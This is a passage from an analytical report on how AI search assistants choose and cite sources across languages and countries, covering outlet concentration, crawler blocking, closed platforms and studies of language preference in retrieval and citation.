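| Google AI Overviews | 1.57 | 1.34 |
| ChatGPT | 1.35 | 1.33 |
| Grok | 1.23 | 1.11 |

These are medians across countries, and every system had a ratio above 1 in most countries. The most cited outlet was also the most visited in only 21 of 76 countries. The systems' rankings of outlets were closer to one another than to the ranking by traffic. In the median country, the correlation was 0.65 between two systems and 0.51 between a system and traffic. Checking ChatGPT's answer by asking Gemini may therefore provide less independent confirmation than people expect.

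Part of the extra concentration could arise because some systems make few citations. A system that makes only ten citations to a country's press can cite at most ten outlets, even if people there read a hundred equally. Carragher and Carley acknowledge that when systems cite few sources, their citations may inevitably look more concentrated than traffic. The large gap between Gemini and Grok suggests that product design also matters.

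Ahrefs built its counts mainly from English questions. Outlets that publish in English made up 26.8% of the sites and received 40.1% of the traffic but 61.9% of the citations. The dataset Yang used includes many questions in other languages, and its citations were also more concentrated than traffic. But it had usable results for at most 31 countries per system, so it confirms the pattern only loosely. In that dataset, assistants cited state-controlled outlets more often when people asked in the country's own language.

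Carragher and Carley estimate that if all search traffic passed through Google's AI Overviews and readers followed the citations, concentration in the American news market would rise by 33%. Paramount Skydance's purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery, which put CBS News and CNN under one owner in October 2026, raises concentration by 10% on the same index. The AI Overviews scenario is extreme, because readers click only about one AI citation in twenty. Its longer-term danger is that outlets may close as they lose readers, leaving fewer independent reports for any model to find.

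### Platforms closed to outside search

Measures of concentration count only what a search engine shows. A platform that blocks outside crawlers can hold much of what people write in a language and still have a zero share of another company's answers.

In South Korea, Naver has more than 60% of the portal search market (변, *AI 검색 확산에도 포털은 네이버 독주…'교차 검증' 수요가 지켰다*, 2026). It also hosts much of what Koreans search for, including blogs, discussion groups called cafes, and a large collection of property listings. In July 2026 OpenAI released its first advertisement made for Korea, which shows ChatGPT helping someone look for a new home. When the newspaper *Electronic Times* tried the same kind of search, ChatGPT cited none of Naver's listings, although anyone can view them in a browser (현, *크롤링 막았더니 반쪽짜리 된 챗GPT…'데이터 가치' 논의 불지펴*, 2026). Naver restricts crawlers' access to its listings, cafes and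 blogs.

Companies cannot get round this by buying Naver's search results. Since 7 September 2026, the terms of Naver's search interface for developers have prohibited feeding the results into an AI system or using them to train or evaluate one, according to 유 (2026), in *AI에 검색결과 못 준다···네이버, 데이터 활용 문턱 높인 이유*. The online retailer Coupang also restricts AI access, requiring written approval from 4 December before AI agents or crawlers enter its services, as 박 reports in *쿠팡, 'AI 에이전트' 무단 접속 금지…'피클' 의식했나* (2026).

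Naver's own AI features can still use the blogs and cite them increasingly often, but an outside assistant misses many first-hand Korean accounts of, say, a neighbourhood or a clinic. It also misses a lot of bad information, because AI-written posts are making the blogs less reliable, according to 박 (2026), in *AI에 밀려나는 네이버 블로거들..."수익 40% 줄었다"*. The loss may be small for a question about voting if the election authority has its own open website.

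Chinese hospitals, local governments and newspapers publish articles through accounts on WeChat, Tencent's messaging app, and readers mostly find them inside the app. We don't know how much Chinese text this keeps from outside search engines. Platforms can also keep essential information in smaller languages out of search results. If a district office in Nepal announces a change of polling place only on Facebook, an assistant that cannot search Facebook will find the old address on the office's website and no sign that it has changed.

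Paywalls close off pages less completely. A crawler may see the headline and first paragraph, or the publisher may let chosen search engines read the full text. Some publishers sell access to AI companies. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) lists the *Wall Street Journal*, *The Times*, *Bild* and *Le Monde* among outlets that admit OpenAI's crawlers but refuse those of other AI companies. In Yang's earlier data, *Le Monde* was among the twenty news outlets that OpenAI's models cited most, but it was not in the top twenty for Google or Perplexity. This is only one newspaper, but such deals could give one assistant better French sources than another. AI companies have less reason to pay for newspapers in languages that few of their customers use.

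### Publishers that block AI crawlers

News publishers block AI companies' crawlers far more often than other sites do. In September 2025, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti checked the robots.txt files of the million most visited sites and found that 10.6% fully blocked GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler. Among 3,668 news outlets, the figure was 34.2%. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) reports that roughly three-quarters of the publishers in its sample had blocked an OpenAI crawler at some point.

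Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 55.4% of outlets rated high for factual reporting blocked GPTBot, compared with 3.7% of those rated low. Blocking seems to affect AI search less than it affects training. Outlets block the crawler that fetches pages at a user's request less often than they block GPTBot, and about 90% or more of the news citations that Yang could rate for quality went to high-quality outlets. Those ratings come from lists that cover English-language media best, so they are weak evidence about other languages.

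A robots.txt file is only a request to crawlers, and some sites block them outright. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that about a quarter of reputable news sites and about a quarter of misinformation sites appeared to block Anthropic's ClaudeBot this way. A count based on robots.txt alone may therefore exaggerate how open misinformation sites are.

Figures by country are scarce. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) cites a survey in which 48% of top news sites across ten countries blocked OpenAI's crawlers at the end of 2023. In Lawenda's own October 2026 study of 3.4 million ordinary sites in five central European countries, the share that opted out of AI training ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic.

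One company, Shoptet, accounts for most of the Czech figure. It hosts online shops and, unless a shop's owner changes the setting, adds a line to the shop's robots.txt file that allows search but not AI training. Without that line, the Czech rate would be 0.84%. A platform with a large share of a small country's sites can thus decide for thousands of owners what AI companies may take.

Shoptet's choice has little effect on what an assistant can fetch. In the Czech Republic, 93% of the opt-outs cover training only, so roughly 0.3% of sites refuse AI search or assistants as well. In Germany, where 45% to 75% of opt-outs cover training only, between 0.2% and 0.4% of sites do. Czech sites opt out more than five times as often as German ones, but they may be just as open to retrieval. The difference could matter more for what models learn in training, since developers who honour the opt-outs will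 train on fewer Czech shops.

Opting out of AI training is also becoming simpler. According to *"한 번 설정으로 AI 학습 거부"…오픈AI·구글·MS·앤트로픽 동참* (남, 2026), OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic have agreed to recognise a single opt-out setting. Previously, site owners had to write a separate rule for each company.

Studies based on Common Crawl undercount sites that opt out, because Common Crawl misses sites that block its crawler. Lawenda also measured this undercount in Slovakia, the only one of the five countries whose national register of web addresses published the full list needed to check. Among Slovak sites listed in Common Crawl, 2.94% opted out, compared with 4.30% in a random sample from the register, which includes sites Common Crawl never reached.

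## Do people who ask in other languages get official and local sources?

Blocked crawlers and closed platforms limit which pages an assistant can reach. Its citations show which of the remaining publishers it relies on. Researchers have compared these citations across languages, mostly by sorting the addresses of the cited pages. They look for official sources and for local ones, meaning any from the reader's own country, including unofficial ones such as private clinics. The two are easy to confuse. For example, the US National Institute of Mental Health is an official source, but it isn't local for a reader in Bogotá.

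### Official and commercial sources in English

Nguyen and colleagues made the most detailed comparison, using questions about mental health. In June and July 2026, seven people manually entered the questions into the free versions of ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews, without logging in. They asked twenty questions in English and three of those in each of Spanish, Japanese, Ukrainian, Hindi, Nepali and Twi, a language of Ghana. They asked each question five times as written and five times with a request for sources, which produced 1,140 answers and 15,942 citations. The researchers sorted the cited sites into nine types.

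| Type of source | Examples | Share of English citations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Government and public health | US agencies, World Health Organization | 22.6 |
| Commercial health | WebMD, GoodRx | 22.6 |
| Academic | PubMed, universities | 21.6 |
| Non-profit and advocacy | American Psychiatric Association | 13.3 |
| Non-profit health systems | Mayo Clinic | 11.6 |
| Encyclopedias | Wikipedia | 3.9 |
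| Social media and video | YouTube, Reddit | 3.0 |
| News | | 0.7 |
| Other | | 0.7 |

The share of citations that go to official sources depends partly on how researchers classify sites. Nguyen and colleagues counted PubMed Central as academic, whereas Allaham and Diakopoulos counted it as a government site. The share also varies by product. Government pages made up 26.4% of ChatGPT's English citations, 20.9% of Perplexity's and 14.2% of Google's. Google cited commercial sites and YouTube more than the other two did. For questions about medication, where companies have the most to sell, a third of the citations went to commercial sites. For questions about a crisis, 41.6% went to non-profit and advocacy groups and 34.5% to government pages.

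This breakdown covers only English questions. For the other languages, Nguyen and colleagues compare how many sources people got and how many of those suited the language.

### Fewer sources, and fewer local ones

On the three questions asked in every language, English answers averaged 12.3 citations and answers in the other languages averaged 9.2, ranging from 11.2 in Spanish to 7.1 in Twi. Much of the gap comes from answers with no citations. ChatGPT gave none in 33% of its Twi answers and 23% of its Japanese ones, and Google gave none for 30% of the Hindi questions. Perplexity averaged between 8.6 and 10.2 in all seven languages, but it displays a nearly fixed number of sources, so its steady count doesn't show that it found equally good pages in Twi.

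The researchers first measured how local the sources were by counting citations to the national domains of countries where people speak each language. They grouped the languages by how much digital material exists in each. National domains received 38.0% of citations in the high-resource languages (Japanese and Spanish), 20.8% in the medium-resource ones (Ukrainian and Hindi) and 3.3% in the low-resource ones (Nepali and Twi). Individual languages follow this pattern much less closely.

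| Language | On a national domain (%) | On a national domain, or with an address that suggests the language (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 77.3 | 78.4 |
| Ukrainian | 31.1 | 42.6 |
| Hindi | 11.8 | 35.9 |
| Spanish | 11.3 | 46.2 |
| Nepali | 3.9 | 24.9 |
| Twi | 2.5 | 37.6 |

The 38.0% average is not representative of Japanese or Spanish. Spanish did slightly worse than Hindi on the count of national domains alone. The wider count also includes foreign-hosted pages, such as MedlinePlus's Spanish section, and puts Twi ahead of Hindi.

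Both counts are rough. The first misses the many local organisations that publish on .org or .com addresses. The second can include pages that don't belong, because the researchers did not check where the links led and address codes can be ambiguous ("tw" is the code for both Twi and Taiwan).

Nguyen and colleagues think the differences reflect the supply of authoritative pages in each language. Japan has many institutions that publish online, while the Ukrainian answers drew heavily on pages that foreign governments had produced for refugees. This explanation is plausible for Nepali and Twi but less convincing for Spanish, because the health ministries of about twenty countries publish in it. Everyone who collected the answers was in the United States, so the products may have cited American pages to match their users' location. When the team sent the same questions through the companies'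 developer interfaces, the share of Spanish citations on national domains rose from 11.3% to 28.4%, so pages from Spanish-speaking countries were evidently available.

### A Spanish page in Texas and in Bogotá

For the woman in Houston, a Spanish page from a US agency is probably the best source available, because it describes the health system she uses. A reader in Bogotá can also use it to learn how doctors diagnose depression, since the symptoms are much the same in both places. Its information on what insurance covers and how to find a therapist is less useful in Bogotá.

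An answer in fluent Spanish that links to a government page can still give someone in danger a crisis number that doesn't work where they live. American agencies tell people with suicidal thoughts to call or text 988, which offers help in Spanish, but dialling 988 in Colombia does not reach that service. Someone in Bogotá would do better to call the city's own Línea 106.

One of the three translated questions asked about help for suicidal thoughts, but the study counted links rather than phone numbers, so it can't show how often this happens. The Spanish version of that question also mistakenly asked about "las ideales suicidios", roughly "the ideal suicides", instead of "ideas suicidas", suicidal thoughts. People in distress make typing mistakes too, but with only three questions per language, one odd phrase affects a third of the Spanish results.

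Spanish speakers had a related problem with ordinary search. *Who Anchors AI Overviews in Health?* (Zha and Chang, 2026) cites a 2021 study of suicide-related Google searches. Information about a crisis line appeared for 53% of the English searches and 13% of the Spanish ones.

Whether a reader in Bogotá gets Colombian pages depends partly on how the product works out where she is. In *Location, Location, Generation*, Chen and Koudas (2026) sent 300 English questions through developer interfaces, varying the location their software declared and the network it used. ChatGPT used the declared location, down to the city, and ignored the network. Gemini used the network instead, and only to identify the country. With no declared location, ChatGPT often asked for one, and otherwise answered as if the user were in the United States. ChatGPT's consumer version, which estimates location from the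 user's internet address, may behave differently.

Among questions whose answers depend on location, ChatGPT's sources differed most between American cities when the topic was public services, because it cited each state's government sites. An assistant that knows where a person is can therefore find the right authority, at least in English and in a country with many official websites.

*Web search in Latin America* varied language and location separately, using questions about news from nine countries in April and May 2025. When the researchers asked in the local language from within the country, an average of 41.3% of the news outlets that search engines returned were domestic, and the share was 3.6 to 11.6 percentage points lower for the four language models. Matching both language and location was therefore not enough to get mostly local news. Domestic outlets averaged more than half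 of the results in every system only in Brazil and Argentina. The domestic share was generally higher where more websites had registered under the national domain, which supports the view that the supply of local websites matters. The models included GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, both long superseded, so the gap between models and search engines may have changed.

### Asking in English from other countries

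English speakers outside the United States can also get mostly foreign sources. In May 2026, Zha and Chang collected Google's AI Overviews for 120 common health searches, setting a different country each time. When they asked in English, 48.2% of the citations were local for Australia and 41.3% for the United Kingdom, compared with 11.5% for Singapore, 2.3% for India and 0.2% for Nigeria, where English is the official language.

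Within the same country, the local share depended heavily on the language of the question. In Japan, it was 16.6% for English questions and 57.5% for Japanese ones. In South Korea, it was 2.7% for English questions and 36.4% for Korean ones. A doctor in Seoul who searches in English because she trained in English may see hardly any Korean guidance.

Zha and Chang also report rises in Singapore (from 11.5% to 40.2%) and Malaysia (from 4.6% to 42.1%) when they switched to what they call the country's native language. They translated the questions only into Chinese, Japanese and Korean, so they presumably used Chinese for both countries. We therefore can't infer from these results what someone who asks in Malay would get.

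These figures also come from web addresses, so they probably understate local material in India and Nigeria, where organisations often use .com or .org. YouTube was the most cited site in the United States and many of the other countries, and even a hospital's video on it counts as neither local nor official. But undercounting is unlikely to explain the whole gap between Australia and Nigeria, and it can't easily explain why the local share in Japan more than triples when only the language changes.

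News follows a similar pattern. *Australian journalism ‘sidelined’ in AI-generated news summaries on Copilot, research shows* (Meade, 2026) reports on a University of Sydney study in which only about a fifth of Copilot's replies to news prompts linked to Australian media. In Canada, the *AI News Audit* (Bridgman and Owen, 2026) found at least one Canadian web address in 52% of the answers it collected. The Canadian figure is higher partly because an answer counts even if all its other links are American.

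### How much the sources change with the language

When a question is asked in another language, an AI assistant can look for different sites or translate what it found on the same ones. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared these two approaches in *Generative Engine Optimization*, using 100 consumer questions about products such as laptops and electric cars. They used a model to translate the English questions into Chinese, Japanese, German, French and Spanish, then sent all six versions to Google's ordinary search and four AI engines.

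For each question, they measured overlap by dividing the number of sites cited in both English and the other language by the number cited in either, as Li and colleagues did for Baidu and Google. If the English and Spanish answers each cite ten sites and share two, the overlap is 2/18, or 0.11. Google's highest average overlap for any combination of product category and language was about the same.

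Claude reused its English sources far more than Google did, and cited mostly English-language sites even when the question was in another language. ChatGPT cited more sites in the user's language than Google did, and the overlap between its English sources and those it cited in other languages was close to zero almost everywhere. For Perplexity and Gemini, this overlap was usually low but reached about 0.22 and 0.32, respectively, for particular products in German.

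Neither approach is clearly better. If Claude relies on a few careful English reviewers, a Japanese reader benefits from their tests but may get recommendations for laptops that shops in Japan don't sell. The local sites ChatGPT uses are more likely to reflect the local market, but its answer then depends on how good that language's review sites are.

The engines were more alike in the kind of site they cited. Across languages, the AI engines cited independent media and review sites most, then the brands' own sites, and social media least. Google showed more social media than the AI engines did, and in most languages other than English it showed brand sites most. A manufacturer's site is the official source for a laptop's battery size, but it isn't neutral about whether the laptop is the best. Independent sites have interests too, since many earn commission on what they recommend.

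These results are for 2025 models, and some of the difference between languages may be ordinary variation between answers. Chen and Koudas later found that when they repeated a request to ChatGPT for a nearby business, the two answers shared only 23% of the businesses they recommended. A newer audit, *Cited Web Sources in LLM Answers about Brands* (2026), found that most of the leading sites were the same across languages, with some exceptions in Lithuanian and Polish. This can be consistent with ChatGPT's low overlap, because a few global sites can top the list in every language while most of the sites cited for any one question differ.

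Marketing firms have far more data, but they sell advice on appearing in AI answers and don't usually compare matching questions. Profound analyzed 3.25 billion citations and reports that social media's share in Google's AI Overviews is about 1.4 times as high for Spanish questions as for English ones, while in ChatGPT it is about half as high. The Spanish and English users may have asked about different things. These differences are still worth testing with translated questions, because a product whose sources look reliable in English could rely heavily on TikTok in Spanish.

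### An election in Taiwan, seen from Sweden

The sources also matter when a question concerns another country's politics. *The Dark Side of LLM-Powered Chatbots* (Kuai, Brantner and colleagues, 2024) tested Microsoft's Copilot in the week before Taiwan's presidential election of January 2024. The researchers asked it about the election, the candidates' views on China, the best candidate and the polls, in English, German, Swedish, traditional Chinese and simplified Chinese. They asked every question from a city in Sweden and collected 200 answers.

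Karlstad University's *New Study Reveals How AI Search Engines Reshape Access to Political News* (2025), which summarises research by Brantner, Karlsson and Kuai, reports that Copilot relied disproportionately on British and American media such as the BBC and *The Economist*, even when the question was in another language. When asked in Swedish, it cited none of Sweden's major commercial news outlets, although they had covered the election. It often cited Swedish Wikipedia, foreign think tanks and American policy organisations instead. English sources can also dominate in Hindi. Suzgun and colleagues describe Hindi answers that draw on English Wikipedia.

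The researchers attribute the absence of Swedish newspapers to publishers opting out of AI crawling. That fits the high rates of blocking among news publishers, but a product that ranks English pages higher would produce a similar result. It is also unclear how much Swedish readers lost. A Stockholm newspaper might explain what the election meant for Sweden, but the BBC may well have had more reporters in Taipei, and the most important local sources on the candidates' positions are Taiwanese.

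### Does a higher share of official sources mean a better answer?

An assistant can link to a good source and still misreport it. Almost half of Copilot's 200 answers contained factual errors, and Kuai and colleagues found that some of these errors were not in the pages it linked to. According to Karlstad University, Copilot introduced errors in about 20% of its citations to professional news outlets. Answers in German were the most often correct, even though Copilot relied on British and American media. Answers in traditional Chinese, the script used in Taiwan, had the most errors.

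An assistant's share of official citations can also rise because it cites less, so a higher share doesn't necessarily mean it is more reliable. Nguyen and colleagues tested gpt-5.4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, through the developer interface. Government pages made up 70.6% of its English citations, compared with 26.4% for ChatGPT. But the model gave no citations in half of its answers across all languages, usually because it had not searched, and it cited only 31 different sites in the whole test.

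Some citations have nothing to do with the question. In the same study, a Hindi question about how doctors diagnose depression produced a citation for tickets to the musical *Hamilton*, apparently because psychiatrists use a questionnaire called the Hamilton Depression Rating Scale. Official pages can be just as irrelevant, or out of date, and still count toward the share of citations that go to official sources.

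The official share matters most when the responsible body decides the answer. A county registrar's page is the authority on how to register in that county, and a crisis service decides which number people should call. In these cases, even an authoritative page from another country's government is a poor substitute. A low official share is less worrying for a question about the symptoms of depression, because a university hospital may explain them as well as a ministry does.

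Researchers could check directly whether a crisis line number in an answer works where the user lives, but neither of the two health studies did.

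## Do models favour documents in some languages over others?

When an assistant cites an American page to a reader in Bogotá, the reader can't tell from the citation whether the search found no Colombian page or found one that the model didn't use. Researchers can distinguish the two cases by giving a model the same pages twice and changing only the language of one page the second time.

### Changing the language of one page

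Ki, Carpuat and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Nepotism*, built a test of this kind from questions on a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Each question came with a few relevant English web pages that human annotators had found. They then used Google Translate to translate the pages into eight other languages.

Next, OpenAI's o3 model wrote a short English report on each question, citing a page after each sentence. Models sometimes cite the wrong page, so the researchers kept a sentence only if at least two of three other models chose the same page as its best support and a separate program judged that the page implied the sentence. This left 792 sentences, each with one known correct source.

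Finally, they gave the model under test the question, the numbered pages and one of these sentences, ending at the opening bracket of the citation. The model had to predict the page number that came next. The researchers did this with every page in English, then again with only the correct page translated. Citation accuracy, Acc, is the share of sentences for which the model's top prediction was the right number, and the gap for a language *ℓ* is

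Δ(*ℓ*) = Acc(correct page in *ℓ*) − Acc(correct page in English).

A negative gap counts as a preference for English. These are the accuracies for three of the six models, in per cent.

| Language of the correct page | Llama-3.3 70B | Gemma-3 27B | Aya 23 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 85.9 | 86.2 | 60.0 |
| French | 77.4 | 79.0 | 48.5 |
| Spanish | 76.0 | 80.2 | 49.1 |
| Chinese | 74.1 | 75.4 | 46.3 |
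| Arabic | 67.3 | 78.4 | 43.2 |
| Bengali | 68.8 | 77.9 | 27.2 |
| Swahili | 67.3 | 74.0 | 22.4 |

All six models did best when the correct page was in English. Accuracy fell by an average of 8 points when the page was in Spanish and 24 when it was in Swahili. The gap was widest when the correct page was in the middle of the list, where models tend to overlook pages whatever their language.

A model that reads Swahili badly would get the same scores as one that reads both versions equally well but prefers the English one. Poor reading probably explains much of Aya 23's collapse in Bengali and Swahili, which its developers don't list among its languages. The English pages also had an advantage, because o3 wrote the sentences from them and may have reused their wording. Ki and colleagues found that the gap did not vary with translation quality, and that similarity between the question and the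 page could not fully explain it. Neither check rules out an effect from wording shared by the sentence and the page.

Another experiment suggests that using foreign-language evidence is harder for models than recognising it. In *XHotpotQA*, Barati, Ghafouri and Minaei-Bidgoli (2026) translated English questions, each requiring facts from two paragraphs, and their paragraphs into a mixture of 24 languages. One model had to pick out the supporting sentences, while others were given those sentences and had to answer the question. The model picking sentences scored about 2 points lower when none of the evidence was in the question's language than when some of it was. The answering models scored 10 to 16 points lower. These comparisons are between different questions, so differences in difficulty could account for some of the drop.

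Readers miss the information on a page whether the model ignored the page or misinterpreted it. Developers need to know which happened, because instructing a model to treat all languages equally won't make it better at interpreting Swahili, for example.

### The pull of the question's language

Ki and colleagues then translated the questions too, and had o3 write its reports in the question's language. They tested four arrangements, with the correct page in either that language or English, and the other pages all in one or the other. In 28 of the 48 combinations of model and language, accuracy was highest when the correct page was in the question's language and the others were in English. If the arrangement made no difference, each one would be expected to have the highest accuracy in about 12 combinations.

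At least in these models, a page seems to attract citations because it is in the question's language, not only because it stands out. A single Spanish page among English ones could be easier to pick because it stands out, but a single English page among Spanish ones stands out just as much, and the other three arrangements together came top only 20 times.

Users often want sources in the language of their question, since someone who asks in Spanish can check a Spanish source. *MLAIRE* (2026), a method for evaluating multilingual search, cites studies in which people preferred results in the language of their query. Its test paired non-English questions with passages that had the same meaning in English and in the question's language. Models answered more accurately from the passage in the question's language and were much more likely to reply in that language.

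The preference does harm when the page in the favoured language is worse. Ki and colleagues used 231 English questions, each with one Wikipedia passage that answered it and one on a related subject that didn't. Compared with when both passages were in English, models cited the useful one less often when only it was translated, and more often when only the other was. Models can therefore cite an irrelevant English passage over a relevant one in another language. A fall in accuracy doesn't establish the researchers' broader suggestion that language influences citations more than relevance does. With two passages to choose from, accuracy would have to drop below 50% before we could say that models follow language more often than relevance.

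### When the documents disagree

Suppose Texas changes its registration deadline and updates its English page a month before its Spanish one. During that month, a search that finds both pages gives the model two conflicting official deadlines. If the model favours the page in the language of the question, the woman in Houston gets the old deadline and her English-speaking neighbour gets the new one.

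Sharma, Murray and Xiao (2025), in *Faux Polyglot*, tested how models from 2023 and 2024 handle conflicting documents in different languages. They invented a festival and a war so that no model could already know about them, and wrote conflicting accounts of each in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Arabic. When a model received two accounts in different languages, its answer drew on the one in the question's language 42% of the time, the other 30%, and both 9%. When neither account was in the question's language, models used English accounts most and Arabic and Hindi ones least, though the differences were modest.

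Models' preference also depended on the kind of question. For broad requests, such as "tell me everything about the festival", they favoured the account in the question's language 57% of the time and the other account 25% of the time. When a question asked for a fact that only one account contained, models found it about equally often in either language, but a user has to know that a fact exists to ask for it.

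Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Where's Waldo?*, found the same contrast in newer models and a much stronger language preference when sources conflict. They looked for facts that appeared in the French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali Wikipedia but not in the matching English article. For each model, they kept only facts that were newer than its training data and that it couldn't supply unaided. They then gave the model both articles and asked the same question in English and in the other language.

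When the English article lacked the fact, the five larger models, including GPT-5.5, did about equally well in both languages, but three small open models did 12 to 18 points worse when asked in English. When the English article instead contained a planted false version of the fact, all eight models tended to follow the article in the question's language. On average, they gave the original fact 55.7 percentage points more often when asked in the language of the article that contained it.

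The effect also appeared when the researchers swapped the two versions. GPT-5.5 gave the English article's version 76.5% of the time when asked in English and 20.4% of the time when asked in the other language. Whether the question was about a local subject made no measurable difference.

Nothing in the articles indicated which version was right, so following the question's language was one way to choose. But it is a bad way if the user never learns that the articles disagreed. Two people asking in different languages could get different answers, each confident and with a citation, and neither would have a reason to search further.

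On the live web, a model would often have other clues, which researchers have studied since at least 2024. Ki and colleagues mention work on how a source's formality, relevance, recency and origin affect whether a model uses it. These qualities can differ between languages. If Nepali government pages are older than the English pages on the same subject, a model might cite the English pages because they are newer, and a simple count of citations would make that look like a preference for English.

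### Who owns a disputed territory?

Wikipedia's editions often differ about territory, where each country's readers may expect a different answer. In *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2024) made BordIRlines, a dataset of questions about whom territories belong to, based on 251 territorial disputes. Each question is written in the languages of all the territory's claimants, and the dataset covers 49 languages in total. The question about Ceuta, a Spanish city on the coast of North Africa that Morocco claims, is in Spanish and Arabic. Software retrieved ten Wikipedia passages for each question from the edition in the question's language, from the English edition, or from the editions in English and all the claimants' languages together.

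When the search covered all these languages, it favoured passages in the question's language. OpenAI's embeddings were 1.29 times as likely to retrieve a passage in that language as one in another, and an open system called M3 was 1.64 times as likely. OpenAI's system also retrieved about 1.7 times as many English passages as M3 did. For questions in English, 93.9% of the retrieved passages were in English.

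The mix of languages in the passages GPT-4o cited differed from the mix in the passages it received. For Korean questions, Korean passages made up 54.7% of what it received but only 28.5% of what it cited. For questions in traditional Chinese, passages in that language made up 34.1% of what it received and 44.9% of what it cited. In smaller languages, the share of citations in the question's language ranged from none to all. With an average of about fifteen questions per language, some of that spread is probably chance.

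The passages given to a model could change its answer. Without passages, GPT-4o assigned the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea to Vietnam when asked in English, Malay, Tagalog or Vietnamese, and to China when asked in Chinese. With only English passages, it named Vietnam even when asked in Chinese, although most of the passages were neutral. GPT-4o-mini tended to assign Crimea to Russia without passages, but switched to Ukraine when given passages that mostly supported Ukraine's claim. When Li and colleagues supplied passages in a different language from the question, the models' usual geopolitical bias reversed.

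In a version of the test that asked for citations, the search returned the same neutral English passage about the Spratlys for questions in every language, but GPT-4o still named Vietnam when asked in Vietnamese and China when asked in simplified Chinese.

Models answered more consistently when given passages in several languages. Consistency here means how often a model gave the same answer about a territory in different languages. For Command-R, a model trained to work with retrieved documents, consistency rose from 64.2% without passages to 74.3% with passages in the question's language, and to 78.7% with passages in all the relevant languages. Passages in the question's language alone lowered GPT-4o's consistency from 79.9% to 77.2%.

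This doesn't necessarily contradict *Where's Waldo?*, in which models read documents in two languages and still gave different answers. Those documents were deliberately contradictory, whereas the Wikipedia passages on territories were often neutral or irrelevant, and only about a fifth discussed a territory's status. A mixed search also gives users in different languages more of the same documents, which helps make their answers consistent if the documents don't conflict.

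Answers in BordIRlines were most consistent when models used English passages for every language. Those answers weren't necessarily better, because this setting could simply spread the English edition's view of a dispute to every other language.

### Is English favoured during retrieval?

A search system often retrieves a long list of passages, then uses a second program, a reranker, to choose the few that the model will read. In *All Languages Matter*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2026) retrieved fifty Wikipedia passages for each question from a collection in thirteen languages and had a reranker choose five. Well over half of its choices were in English or the question's language.

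To estimate how much this lowers performance, they had a model answer each question separately from each language's passages and kept the answer that scored best. For a small Llama model, the average score rose from 48.9 to 63.6, so the fifty passages evidently often contained something more useful than what the reranker chose. No real system could reach 63.6, though, because the method allows up to thirteen attempts per question and uses the correct answer to choose between them, which means some of the improvement is luck.

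*Enhancing Multilingual RAG Systems with Debiased Language Preference-Guided Query Fusion* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of the apparent preference for English reflects where the evidence is. People originally asked the test questions in English, and translators put them into other languages. English Wikipedia contained the passage marked as the source in 73% of cases, and no other edition listed in the paper contained it in more than 1.4%. A search system that returns English pages for such questions may therefore be returning the pages that contain the evidence.

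Park and colleagues calculated how strongly each retriever would favour each language given the amount of text, the location of the evidence and the subjects of the questions, and treated the remainder as preference. Before this correction, English documents scored highest for five of the seven non-English question languages. Afterwards, they scored highest for three (French, Italian and Spanish). Park and colleagues conclude that retrievers mainly favour documents in the question's language. However, when English questions are included, the matching language scored highest for only four of the eight question languages.

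Wang and colleagues find useful evidence scattered across many languages, while Park and colleagues find most of it in English. But the two studies count different things. Annotators had marked source passages in English Wikipedia, and the corresponding French article may contain the same fact unmarked. If this is common, Park and colleagues' correction explains away too much of the preference for English.

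### When the evidence is in another language

An agent that runs its own searches can make up for a poor first result, but only if it searches in the right language. In *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) took 830 hard English questions with a fixed collection of documents and translated the supporting documents into a mixture of languages. The accuracy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best agent they tested, fell from 64.7% to 48.8% when the documents were spread evenly over twelve languages, including English, and to 42.3% when all the documents for a question were in one assigned language. The agent ran about 35 searches per question instead of 29, but did not recover the lost accuracy.

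The researchers also gave the other three agents all the supporting documents, so they didn't have to search. Translation then reduced accuracy by 4 to 13 points, compared with 20 to 23 points when the same agents had to search. Modern models can read much of this foreign-language evidence, so most of the accuracy loss comes from failing to find it.

*CocoonBench*, published in November 2026, tests whether agents can choose the right languages on the live web. In one task, two clues lead to the Bosnian town of Čelinac. The first involves a church named only in French in the underlying database, and the second involves an abbot named there only in Serbian. An agent has to follow both clues and notice that they lead to the same town.

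The developers built 200 such tasks from Wikidata, Wikipedia's database. They checked that the clues together fit only one answer, and that removing any clue would allow other answers. Each task needs names from at least two languages, counting only names that have no English or Chinese version in the database. The question describes these people and places without naming them. Agents could spend up to six hours on each task.

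Of the ten models tested, Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest average accuracy (69.7%) and DeepSeek-V4-Flash the lowest (33.8%). For each wrong answer they could classify, the researchers recorded where the search first went wrong.

| What went wrong | Share of classifiable errors (%) |
|---|---|
| Stayed in the question's language or got no further than English | 5.8 |
| Switched to a language that did not help | 22.2 |
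| Reached some of the necessary languages but not all | 37.8 |
| Reached all the languages but missed some of the evidence | 32.3 |
| Came across the answer but did not give it | 1.9 |

The first three rows make up 65.7% of the errors, allowing for rounding. Agents readily switched languages but struggled to work out which ones they needed and to visit all of them.

The researchers asked every question in English, in Chinese and in a language connected with one of the clues. Using a clue's language made agents much less likely to stop after finding only some of the languages. This mistake accounted for 13.5% of errors, instead of about 51%. But using a clue's language also roughly doubled the share of errors in which agents switched to an unhelpful language. For example, an agent asked a question in Serbian might search in Serbian and then in Croatian, when the other clue is in French.

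The count of necessary languages depends on the names in Wikidata. A web page may list an English name that Wikidata lacks for the church, and an agent could then find the church without searching in French. The table also covers only failures, and agents that answered correctly may have skipped some of the same languages.

### Why hard tests don't give an everyday failure rate

*CocoonBench* excludes any task whose answer turned up in a preliminary set of single-language searches. That filter would remove most questions about voter registration or the symptoms of depression, so Claude Opus 4.8's score of 69.7% doesn't mean that it gets three in ten ordinary multilingual questions wrong.

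Suppose a share *s* of everyday questions really does require evidence from two languages, and that agents fail on a share *h* of those and a share *e* of the rest. The overall failure rate is then

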